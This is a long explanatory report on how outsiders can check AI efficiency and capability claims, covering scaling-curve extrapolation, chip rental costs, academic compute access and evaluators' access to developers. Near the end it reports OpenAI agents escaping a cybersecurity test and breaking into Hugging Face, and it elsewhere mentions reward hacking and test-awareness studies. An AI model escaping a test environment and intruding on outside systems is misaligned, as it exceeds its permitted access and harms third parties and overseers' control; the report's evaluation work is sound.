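To test a claim that a new method is k times more efficient, researchers usually train small models, which keeps the cost down. They train several sizes with both the old and the new method, record the pretraining loss and fit a curve to the results for each method:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

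C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never completely predictable. The constants a and b come from the fit. Subtracting E turns the curve into a straight line on logarithmic axes, and b is how steeply that line falls.

The gain k is how much more compute the old method needs to reach the same loss. If both lines have the same slope, k is the same at every size, and a test on small models gives the right answer for large ones. If the new method has a steeper line, the gain grows with the compute C that the old method uses:

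k(C) ∝ C^(1 − b_old/b_new)

Suppose b is 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one. The gain then grows in proportion to C^0.2, so it rises about 1.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A method that saves no compute in a small test would be about 16 times as efficient with a million times the compute.

This has happened with some of the most important advances. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared two designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*: the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, an older design that the Transformer began to replace in 2017. They trained models of both designs, with 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The Transformer improved faster with scale than the LSTM did.

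| Scale of the comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| High loss, about 10^15 operations for the Transformer | 7.9-fold |
| Lower loss, within the range of the experiments | 29-fold |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77-fold |

A laboratory that tested only at the smallest scale would have found a real improvement, but only a tenth as large as the one at the scale of 2017. The difference grew further with larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical compute level for 2023, switching to even an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

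A small test can also miss an improvement completely. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and colleagues published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. The rule favoured larger models too strongly, partly because the team derived it from small ones. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule named Chinchilla after one of its models. The two rules give similar results within the range Kaplan's team tested, so another experiment of the same size would probably not have exposed the mistake. At the scale of 2023, correcting it gave a 3.7-fold improvement.

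*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests two reasons why the correction took two years. The error mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. The first reason is reassuring for developers, since they found the problem soon after it began to matter. But an outside tester without a budget for large runs could not have found it.

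Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Scher notes that, according to industry researchers, many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly at larger scale. A promising small result is therefore a reason to test at the next size up, and a method that disappoints in a small test may still be useful.

The figure of 352 has the same weakness, because Gundlach's team reached it by extrapolation. The fitted lines begin at 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the compute level at which the team applied them. Over that range, small errors in slope have a large effect. In the example with slopes of 0.08 and 0.10, changing the first to 0.078 would raise the final gain from 16-fold to 21-fold, while changing it to 0.082 would lower the gain to 12-fold. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might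 narrow the gap. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the gain grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold between models that the team actually trained.

Some methods can be tested on small models. Gundlach's team also removed four later improvements from a modern Transformer, including changes to how the network keeps track of word order. The versions with and without these improvements had nearly the same slope, so the improvements probably help large models about as much as small ones. Most of the individual changes the team tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two.

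Developers also can't simply multiply several small gains to get the total. When the team combined all the improvements it had tested, including the switch from the LSTM, the total gain was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate results gave 21.7-fold. A developer that multiplies the gains from a dozen experiments may therefore claim a much larger improvement than the finished model achieves.

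### More efficient than what?

An efficiency claim also needs a named baseline. For example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all trained with the same method, appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. The same models are about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale, so their efficiency doesn't grow relative to that baseline. Both results are correct, so a tester has to know which older method the developer used as the baseline and at what scale.

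An independent test should also tune the baseline as much as the new method, because a developer has little reason to search for settings that make the old method perform well. For example, researchers long thought that SGD, a simple training procedure, was much worse than Adam, the usual one, for training Transformers, but later work found only a small difference with the right settings.

To test a claim about an old level of capability, a tester can train a complete model instead of extrapolating. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has published nanochat, a small system that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s. That run costs $73, so checking the 600-fold saving costs less than many agent benchmark runs.

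But the run doesn't show where the saving came from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough guess: a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips and 8-fold from better training text. These multiply to 600, but so would many other combinations. To isolate the effect of the learning methods, a tester would have to train the old and new designs on the same chips and the same text.

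Methods from the leading laboratories are harder to test, because developers keep most of them secret. An outsider who doesn't know what a developer changed can't run even a small training experiment to test it.

### What can smaller models predict?

A forecast that more compute will bring a new ability is about a model that nobody has trained yet. Some properties of such a model are easy to predict. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, and it was very close to the actual loss.

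Loss alone is a poor guide to what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan's December 2026 post for Anthropic, reports that GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores far higher on capability. Predictions from loss also assume that the training method stays the same as the model grows, but developers often change it between models.

Particular abilities are harder to predict, partly because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any error ruins it, and each tenfold increase in training compute halves the error rate per step:

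| Training compute | Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 61% |

Someone who measured only complete successes would see almost none from the first two models and then a sudden new ability. That choice of measurement makes the ability hard to predict here. Errors per step fall steadily across all five models, so a tester who measured them in the first three could predict the other two quite well.

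OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It averaged the logarithms of the success rates, a measure that changes smoothly even when most attempts fail.

Better measurement doesn't always make it possible to predict how larger models will perform. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a worse score for GPT-4, but it did far better than all of them. For many important abilities, such as running a research project, no one knows what all the steps are or how to score partial success.

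The Riemann hypothesis also shows how badly people predict particular achievements. A week before the proof, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one in 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" about a month before the proof. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. These forecasts were about dates and didn't come from scaling curves, so they don't show that scaling laws failed. But general progress in AI was fairly steady over those months, and even well-informed people could not tell when it would be enough to solve this problem.

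### Must developers build the larger system to find out?

Strictly speaking, the only way to learn what a larger model can do is to build it, because an extrapolation can always fail at the next size. The evidence on the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule supports this, since in both cases small experiments were a poor guide to results at scale. Gundlach's team adds that a method could even do worse than its rivals in small models and better in large ones.

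But a forecast about a very large model usually implies something about medium-sized ones, which developers can test first. They could train models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute, and publish a predicted range of results before each run. Together, the three runs would use about 11% of the full run's compute. If the results kept falling outside the predicted ranges, developers would have reason to doubt the forecast before paying for the largest model. Otherwise, they would only have to extrapolate over a tenfold increase in compute to reach the full model, instead of a thousandfold one.

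Developers already rely on smaller runs in this way. Ted Moskovitz leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to turn compute into better models. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026), he describes passing experimental results to the people who plan the big training runs, to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. A company would have no reason to do this if it could learn nothing about large models from small ones.

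Outsiders can do some of the checking without training a model. Several developers publish open-weight models in a range of sizes, and a tester can measure how an ability changes across them. Testers can also give a weaker model more inference compute to estimate what a stronger one could do, at least until the weaker model's scores level off. If an existing model succeeds once in hundreds of attempts, a larger one will probably succeed more often.

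These methods work worst when smaller models show no sign of an ability, even after many attempts and with credit for partial success. Building a larger model may then be the only real test. But a model ten times larger would still provide a first answer, so there is little reason to go straight to one a hundred times larger.

Even the intermediate runs are too expensive for most outsiders. At the chip speed calculated for DeepSeek and $2.74 per chip-hour, a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $2.2 billion, and a run a tenth of that size about $220 million. Only a developer or a government could pay for the whole series. But if the developer publishes its predictions before training, anyone with access to the finished models can test the predictions, paying only for inference.

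## When does a tester need its own accelerators?

Many of the best-known capability claims are about closed models, which testers can't run on their own accelerators. A tester with a thousand chips who wanted to check Claude Fable 5.2's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, would still need to use a service that Anthropic allows to run the model.

Chips become useful when the tester has the model's parameters, or when the test itself includes training a model.

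### What can a tester run on its own chips?

A tester with enough accelerators can run an open-weight model without relying on a hosting company, and one benchmark needs only modest hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* replays real coding-agent sessions on an open model with 397 billion parameters. Its July 2026 figures imply that one H100 processes about 15 million tokens an hour, most of them text the model has already read. GPT-6 Astra's run on Terminal-Bench-Science used 2.3 billion tokens. If the sessions were similar, the open model would need about 155 H100-hours to process that many tokens, or 19 hours on an eight-chip server.

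Some agent tests need the tester's own chips even when the model is closed. The model can run in the developer's data centre while the agent's experiments run on the tester's chips. METR's RE-Bench, for example, gives agents seven machine-learning research problems, with eight hours and one to six H100s for each. Hugging Face calculates that one pass through all seven takes 56 to 336 H100-hours.

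Work on a model's internals also requires the parameters. An API usually returns only text, not the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce its answer. Researchers study those numbers to find out, for example, whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Others retrain a model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, so they can measure what it can do. With a closed model, outsiders can do this work only if the developer gives them access.

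The table shows how long several jobs would occupy one eight-chip server and what the same chip time would cost at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per H100-hour.

| Job | Chip-hours | Time on eight chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, run the size of Astra's | 155 | 19 hours | $430 |
| RE-Bench, one pass | 56 to 336 | 7 to 42 hours | $150 to $920 |
| HELM, one open model (2022) | 540 to 4,200 | 3 to 22 days | $1,500 to $11,500 |
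| The Well, one design | 960 | 5 days | $2,600 |
| The Well, four designs | 3,840 | 20 days | $10,500 |

A tester who ran one of these jobs a month would leave the server idle most of the time, except with the largest models on HELM or the full comparison on The Well. Researchers who study how abilities develop during training have a steadier workload. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released 154 saved versions of each of its 16 Pythia models, or 2,464 in all. Yotam Perlitz and colleagues noted that testing every saved version of a model can cost more than pretraining it.

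### Buying or renting

The simplest comparison divides the purchase price by the rent:

break-even hours = price per chip / rent per chip-hour

Buying an H100 at its launch price of $34,000 breaks even with renting one at $2.50 an hour after 13,600 hours, or about 19 months of constant use. Both prices have since changed, and a purchased chip also needs a server. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for an H100 without a server in 2025. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices for complete eight-chip servers. Per chip, these are $40,555 for a new H100 server, $30,750 for a refurbished one and $68,035 for a new server with the more recent B300. The B300 price comes to about $544,000 per server, close to the $550,000 that Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, reported for the United States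 in April. For each type of server in the index, the highest asking price is about 1.7 times the lowest.

Rents vary even more. EconoTimes gives $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals in mid-October. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated that month, lists $5.97 for an H100 reserved in advance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The table uses Nebius' October list price for the B300.

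| Chip and type of rental | Purchase price | Rent per hour | Break-even with constant use | Break-even if used a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, older figures | $34,000 | $2.50 | 19 months | 6.2 years |
| New H100, transaction price | $40,555 | $2.74 | 20 months | 6.8 years |
| Refurbished H100, transaction price | $30,750 | $2.74 | 15 months | 5.1 years |
| New H100, AWS reservation | $40,555 | $5.97 | 9 months | 3.1 years |
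| New B300, Nebius list price | $68,035 | $9.50 | 10 months | 3.3 years |

The current figures hardly change the result for a tester who can rent at the transaction price. Utilisation, the share of time the chips are in use, matters much more. A tester who uses a new H100 a quarter of the time would need almost seven years to break even, and one who uses it a tenth of the time would need 17 years.

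Running costs make buying less attractive, because rent already includes them. Electricity adds little, since an H100 drawing 1,000 watts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents an hour to power. Staff cost more. If an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spends a quarter of their time maintaining one eight-chip server, their time and the electricity together move the break-even point for a new H100 from 20 months of constant use to 26. If the chips are in use a quarter of the time, it moves from seven years to 37, because the engineer costs the same whether the chips are busy or idle. A renter also needs technical help, but not someone to replace broken parts.

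On the other hand, the owner can sell the server. Refurbished H100 servers cost only 24% less than new ones, a difference of about $9,800 per chip. If an owner lost that much by reselling after a year, buying would be cheaper than renting at $2.74 an hour per chip once the chips were busy about 41% of the time, before running costs. The real loss would be larger, since a dealer pays less for a used server than it charges. Asianet Newsable reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found older chips hold their value unusually well, with rents 9% to 143% above the level that steady depreciation over six years would imply.

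Such values may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply late in 2026. But new servers may become more expensive. Nvidia has told customers that some systems will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia customers have been notified of AI server price increases exceeding 15%*. A tester who buys chips therefore takes on the risk of changing chip prices, while a tester on a short rental leaves most of that risk with the cloud company.

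Chips also become outdated. Epoch AI finds that computing performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The difference between generations can be greater for running large models. In SemiAnalysis' test, a B300 produced five to seven times as many tokens per dollar as an H100, so running an agent benchmark on a refurbished H100 can cost more than running it on a newer chip, even if the H100 is cheap to buy.

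An owned server can also become too small. Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3, which would not fit on eight H100s. Buying 64 new H100s in complete servers would cost about $2.6 million. Renting them for a two-day test would cost about $8,400 at the transaction price, or $18,300 at the AWS reservation price.

Hyperscalers can own chips much more cheaply than a tester could, because they buy in bulk and have enough customers to keep the chips busy. SemiAnalysis puts a hyperscaler's full cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 an hour, less than half the transaction rent. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

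### Why own or reserve chips despite the cost?

A tester with enough money can still fail to find chips to rent. In early 2026, cloud companies had no GPUs of any type left to rent on demand, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had sold out completely. Listed prices gave little warning because providers seldom change their on-demand rates, so a shortage first shows up as a lack of free machines. SemiAnalysis' price history, in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, lists on-demand H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in January and as sold out from February to April.

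Shortages affect short rentals most because these often depend on the capacity left after a provider has signed its long contracts. Large AI laboratories made this worse by renewing contracts for older chips, which kept those chips off the market. Some smaller customers have responded by committing for longer. Neysa, an Indian cloud company, told Mint in *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* that customers who used to want contracts of 6 to 12 months now sign for at least three years, and that some order their own chips. A three-year contract protects against shortages, but a tester with only occasional work would pay for a lot of idle time, much as it would if it owned the chips.

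A short reservation is usually better for a tester. AWS (2026) lets customers reserve between one and 64 servers up to eight weeks ahead, for as long as six months. Customers pay in advance, and they pay more than the market rate for the guarantee. An example in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives a price of $3.93 an hour for a reserved H100 in March 2025. By October 2026 the price had risen 52%, to $5.97. At that price, a 960-hour test on The Well costs $5,700, still far less than one server.

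Testers who want their own chips so that they can repeat a test later on exactly the same model can rent chips instead, if the model is open-weight and the old software still runs on the rented chips. The downloaded file never changes, and keeping it takes only disk space. If the model is closed, the developer can change or withdraw it, and nobody outside can then repeat an earlier test.

Keeping test questions secret is a better reason for a tester to own accelerators. A benchmark becomes less useful if its questions get into training data, because a model may then remember answers instead of working them out. A tester who uses a hosting company has to send it every question, but an open-weight model running on the tester's own server can answer without the questions leaving the building. A rented server offers most of this protection, since the tester controls the software, though the cloud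 company still controls the machine. Owning chips doesn't help with a closed model, because the tester has to send the questions to the developer's service and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them or train on them.

Some tests involve dangerous material, such as details of a biological weapon or an unpatched flaw in widely used software. A government institute may not be allowed to send this material to an ordinary commercial service, but it still may not have to buy chips. AWS offers B200 and B300 reservations in a separate part of its cloud for the US government, for about 4% more than its standard US price. Whether that is secure enough depends on the material and the institute's rules. Buying probably makes the most sense for an institute that regularly tests open-weight models on material it can't send to any cloud, and has enough work to keep the chips busy.

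### Public research computers

Few academic groups have many chips of their own. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Public research computers can fill some of this gap, because researchers apply for time on them instead of paying for it.

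The United States has two main programmes. ACCESS, funded by the National Science Foundation, approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through a competitive review. It has served more than 2,000 institutions. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which is now working out how the permanent programme will operate. The current award behind ACCESS ends in 2027, so a tester can't yet know what rules will apply after that.

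The programmes are open to researchers across the country, but from 2014 to 2023, those at the best-funded, most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer point out that applying takes time and administrative help, which smaller institutions have less of.

Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The European Union's JUPITER, in Germany, opened two months later with about 24,000 of the same chips. Researchers in Britain apply for computing time through calls run by UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body. EuroHPC, the body behind the EU's shared supercomputers, runs its own calls for researchers and gives start-ups and small companies free time for AI projects.

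These machines are large compared with most tests. All of Isambard-AI's chips working together could run The Well's four-design comparison in about 42 minutes. Applying for time is therefore a bigger obstacle than the supply of chips. A tester has to explain in advance what the work is for and how much time it needs, and testing competes with climate models, drug research and AI training. By the time an application passes review, a newer model may have replaced the one the tester wanted to examine.

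Public computers suit open-weight models and tests that include training. Donated API credits serve the same purpose for closed models, but the developer decides who gets them.

### Sharing results instead of repeating runs

Testers could also save compute by publishing their results in a form that others can use. Hugging Face describes how a laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run much the same models and benchmarks. Most publish only a final score, often without the scaffold, the instructions to the model or the random settings, so others can't build on their work.

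Every Eval Ever, a project run by a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common file format for results. It includes a standard description of how the tester ran the model, programs that check whether a file is complete, and converters for the output of popular testing software such as HELM and Inspect AI. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection.

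Shared records are most useful when they include every step of each attempt as well as the total score. Another researcher can then regrade the answers under different rules, look for reward hacking or measure how often the agent's tools failed, without running the model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored much lower on the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard than in Anthropic's own run, and comparing the two sets of attempts task by task could show whether the scaffold, the time limit or the grading made the difference.

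Hugging Face argues that if groups used each expensive result just twice, they would save more than with all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. That seems too optimistic for agent benchmarks, since using a result twice halves the cost per use, and choosing tasks of medium difficulty already saves at least that much. But sharing results doesn't make the measurement less precise, and it also works for tests that include training, which no general method can shorten.

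To check whether a developer's published records are accurate, an outsider has to repeat at least some of the attempts. A random sample of tasks would often be enough to expose a large discrepancy. Detailed records can reveal secret questions or teach future models how to pass the test, so some testers will have to limit who sees them.

### Would more testing raise demand for chips?

Repeating the Princeton leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000, a large sum for a university group. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is about $320,000 every four minutes.

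The $320,000 covers nine models from 2025 or earlier, at about $36,000 each. Agents on newer tests cost about 13 times as much per attempt, which would bring this to roughly $460,000 per model. If 20 independent organisations each tested 50 models a year at $500,000 per model, they would spend $500 million a year in total, probably far more than all outside testers spend now.

Developers still spend far more than that. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's spending in its latest quarter comes to almost $40 billion a year. The testers' $500 million would be about 0.6% of the two companies' combined spending. At $2.74 an hour per chip, it would rent about 21,000 H100s for a year, or 0.1% of the computing power that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. The testers' tokens would probably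 use fewer chips than that, because token prices also cover the developer's other costs and any profit.

Much more demanding tests could have a visible effect. To rule out a 5% success rate on each of 50 week-long tasks, a tester would need 59 attempts per task. At a billion tokens per attempt and GPT-6 Astra's average price of $2.17 per million tokens, that would cost $6.4 million per model. If all 20 organisations did this for all 50 models, they would spend $6.4 billion a year, or 7% of the two developers' spending. But this total uses the highest estimate of tokens per task, and the organisations would have little reason to run the same test 20 times if they could share the results.

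Testing is therefore unlikely to cause a chip shortage, since using an extra 64 H100s for two days makes no difference to the world market. But a shortage can easily disrupt testing. In March 2026, a tester might not have found those 64 H100s at any price.

Claims about training are the exception. A single training run of 10^27 operations would cost about $2.2 billion in chip rent, more than four times what the 20 organisations would spend on their $500,000 tests in a year. If outsiders had to repeat frontier training runs to check developers' claims, they would need about as many chips as the developers.

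## Who can test frontier models now, and what holds them back?

Few outsiders could repeat a frontier training run, but universities, nonprofits, companies and governments all test finished models. These testers may lack enough chips or money, access to the model or to the developer's evidence about it, or permission to publish their findings. The main limit differs from group to group.

| Testers | Usual resources | Tightest limit |
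|---|---|---|
| University groups | A few GPUs, small grants, sometimes free credits | Money for testing closed models, chips for work that includes training |
| Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR | Donations, and free tokens from developers | Access to unreleased models and internal evidence |
| Companies that a developer hires, such as Accenture | The developer's fees | Permission to publish |
| Government institutes | Public money, agreements with developers | Access, which developers mostly grant voluntarily |

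### The compute divide

The concern that universities lack the chips for serious AI research is older than ChatGPT. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed found that large technology companies and elite universities had increased their presence at major computer science conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off, while lower-ranked universities had lost ground. They blamed unequal access to computing power, which they called the compute divide. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams had become rarer in the most compute-intensive research, and concluded that universities would probably do less to scrutinise the models that companies build.

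Newer figures support the first part of this argument. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from a university. They cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs. Two larger studies of published papers are consistent with that result.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. About three-quarters came from universities. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. Only about one paper in six gave the number, so the team also surveyed 229 first authors. They could compare the survey answers with published figures for 140 papers. The authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 65 cases and fewer in 21. Some had not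 counted experiments that were left out of the final paper.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from universities and companies, collected from three conferences on language processing. It measures the largest set-up in each paper by multiplying the number of GPUs by their peak speed. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 median equals the peak speed of four Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, or slightly more than one H100 at the same precision.

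That is a 14-fold increase in five years. If training compute for the largest models grew fivefold a year over the same period, it rose about 3,000-fold. Training compute also depends on how long the chips run, so the two measures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between typical researchers and leading developers has widened.

### Does more hardware lead to more influential research?

Papers that used more GPU capability tended to be cited only slightly more. In Chen and colleagues' data, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability had 84% to 90% of the capability reported in a given year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. After adjusting for topic, conference, year and team size, ten times the capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile. Adding GPU capability to the statistical model increased the share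 of variation between papers that it explained by less than half a percentage point.

A few papers may benefit much more than the typical one. In another of the study's models, which gives more weight to heavily cited papers, ten times the capability is associated with 61% more citations. Hao and colleagues found that citations correlate only modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total computing speed. These results don't show that GPUs caused the citations, since well-funded laboratories also tend to have well-known researchers.

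Both studies compare papers that researchers managed to finish with the chips they had, so they reveal little about the work that the compute divide prevents. A group with four GPUs chooses a topic other than training a frontier model, so there is no failed attempt to publish. Only 13% of the papers in the earlier study dealt with pretraining, the one area that used significantly more GPUs, while almost half dealt with running finished models. Besiroglu and colleagues were also worried about scrutiny, which citations measure poorly. A paper that shows that a developer's score is wrong can be important even if few researchers cite it.

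Laboratories can't run closed models on their own GPUs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the divide is increasingly about access to models and budgets as well as ownership of GPUs.

Almost any top research university could afford to check a single benchmark score, but few could thoroughly test every new model. Running GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science cost about $5,000, while testing one new model on a wide range of benchmarks, with eight attempts per task, might cost $460,000. Allen and Taufer calculate that a typical top research university spends $14.9 million a year on computing research, or $6.1 million in states that have historically received little federal research money. Testing one model this widely would take about 3% of the larger budget and 7.5% of the smaller.

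Raising the money has also become harder. In fiscal 2025, the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of applications that succeeded fell from 26% to 19%.

### Free access for researchers

Developers offer some academics free credits or accounts. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) studied the public terms of ten access programmes in September 2026. AI developers run six of them, including OpenAI's credits for researchers and Anthropic's accounts for scientific teams. A US public agency, two universities and a consortium run the others. The study classified each programme's terms using two separate AI-assisted readings.

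| Finding | Programmes, out of ten |
|---|---|
| States who may apply | 9 |
| Does not state how long access lasts | 6 |
| Gives no measure of use or results | 7 |
| Does not state who is responsible for how people use the access | 5 to 7 |
| Does not clearly let the recipient start work without further approval | 8 or 9 |

Lavinda expected the programmes to contain many hidden requirements for universities, but both readings found only three in total. The problems came mostly after the award. The last row is the least certain, because it includes unclear cases and the two readings agreed on only half of the programmes.

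Lavinda also received one award and tracked what happened to it. The university's rules told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked for permission to use a 25-person workspace with public and unrestricted data. The system created a ticket, but no one had replied after 18 days or by the time the paper came out. This case shows how an award can go unused, but not how often that happens, and ten programmes are a small sample of a field that changes quickly.

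Most of the programmes support research that uses AI, and they rarely track what recipients do with their access, so the number of awards doesn't show how much independent testing they fund. Lavinda proposes that programmes publish the share of recipients who start using their access, how long they take to start and whether they are still using it after about 90 days.

### Do independent evaluators have enough money and time?

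METR's funding has grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). At $500,000 per model, $71 million would pay for about 140 thorough tests, but METR also has to pay salaries, and the money may arrive over several years. Its staff has grown more slowly, from 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, to fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026.

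METR takes no payment from developers, but it receives free tokens from them and works with their unreleased models. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It could now afford to give up some of the free tokens, since testing 50 released models a year at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, about a third of the new commitments.

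METR can't buy access to a model that is not on sale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. Twelve of them involved a partnership with the developer, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are open-weight.

Even with a developer's permission, evaluators often get little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It received four and reduced the scope of its test. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A policy expert at Palisade Research, another nonprofit tester, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

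More accelerators would do little to solve this problem. A tester can already run many attempts at once through an API. The slow part is designing tests for an unfamiliar model, checking for reward hacking and deciding whether failures came from the model or the set-up. SecureBio would have needed more specialists to do that in four days, and even with them it could not have repeated a test with unclear results after the deadline.

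### What may evaluators publish?

In September 2026 the chief executives of the largest American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that included a promise to work with independent evaluators. It set no rules for how evaluators would do their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

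According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that on October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that reports could reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators could take information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. One source said that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by October 8.

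A week later Anthropic announced that it had given METR employee-like access, and explained its approach in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to many internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

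| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, such as SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Requires Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Requires no approval, but Anthropic can redact parts |
| Third, such as METR | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the second level |

At the second and third levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, which warns readers that something important may be missing. But even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Without the design, an evaluator can't check which changes to a model made it more efficient.

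Other safeguards for trade secrets could limit how many companies evaluators can cover. One proposal would bar individual evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. If METR put six people into each of four companies under that rule, it would need 24 people, about half of its full-time staff.

Access also affects what evaluators choose to write. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, to investigate. The two groups planned a two-day visit but spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received more complete records of the agents' actions only on the last visit.

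Both groups stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators after an incident. An evaluator can therefore feel pressure to soften a report even when it receives no money and the developer has no veto.

Employees may also be reluctant to speak. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, since evaluators who have only records may not know what to look for.

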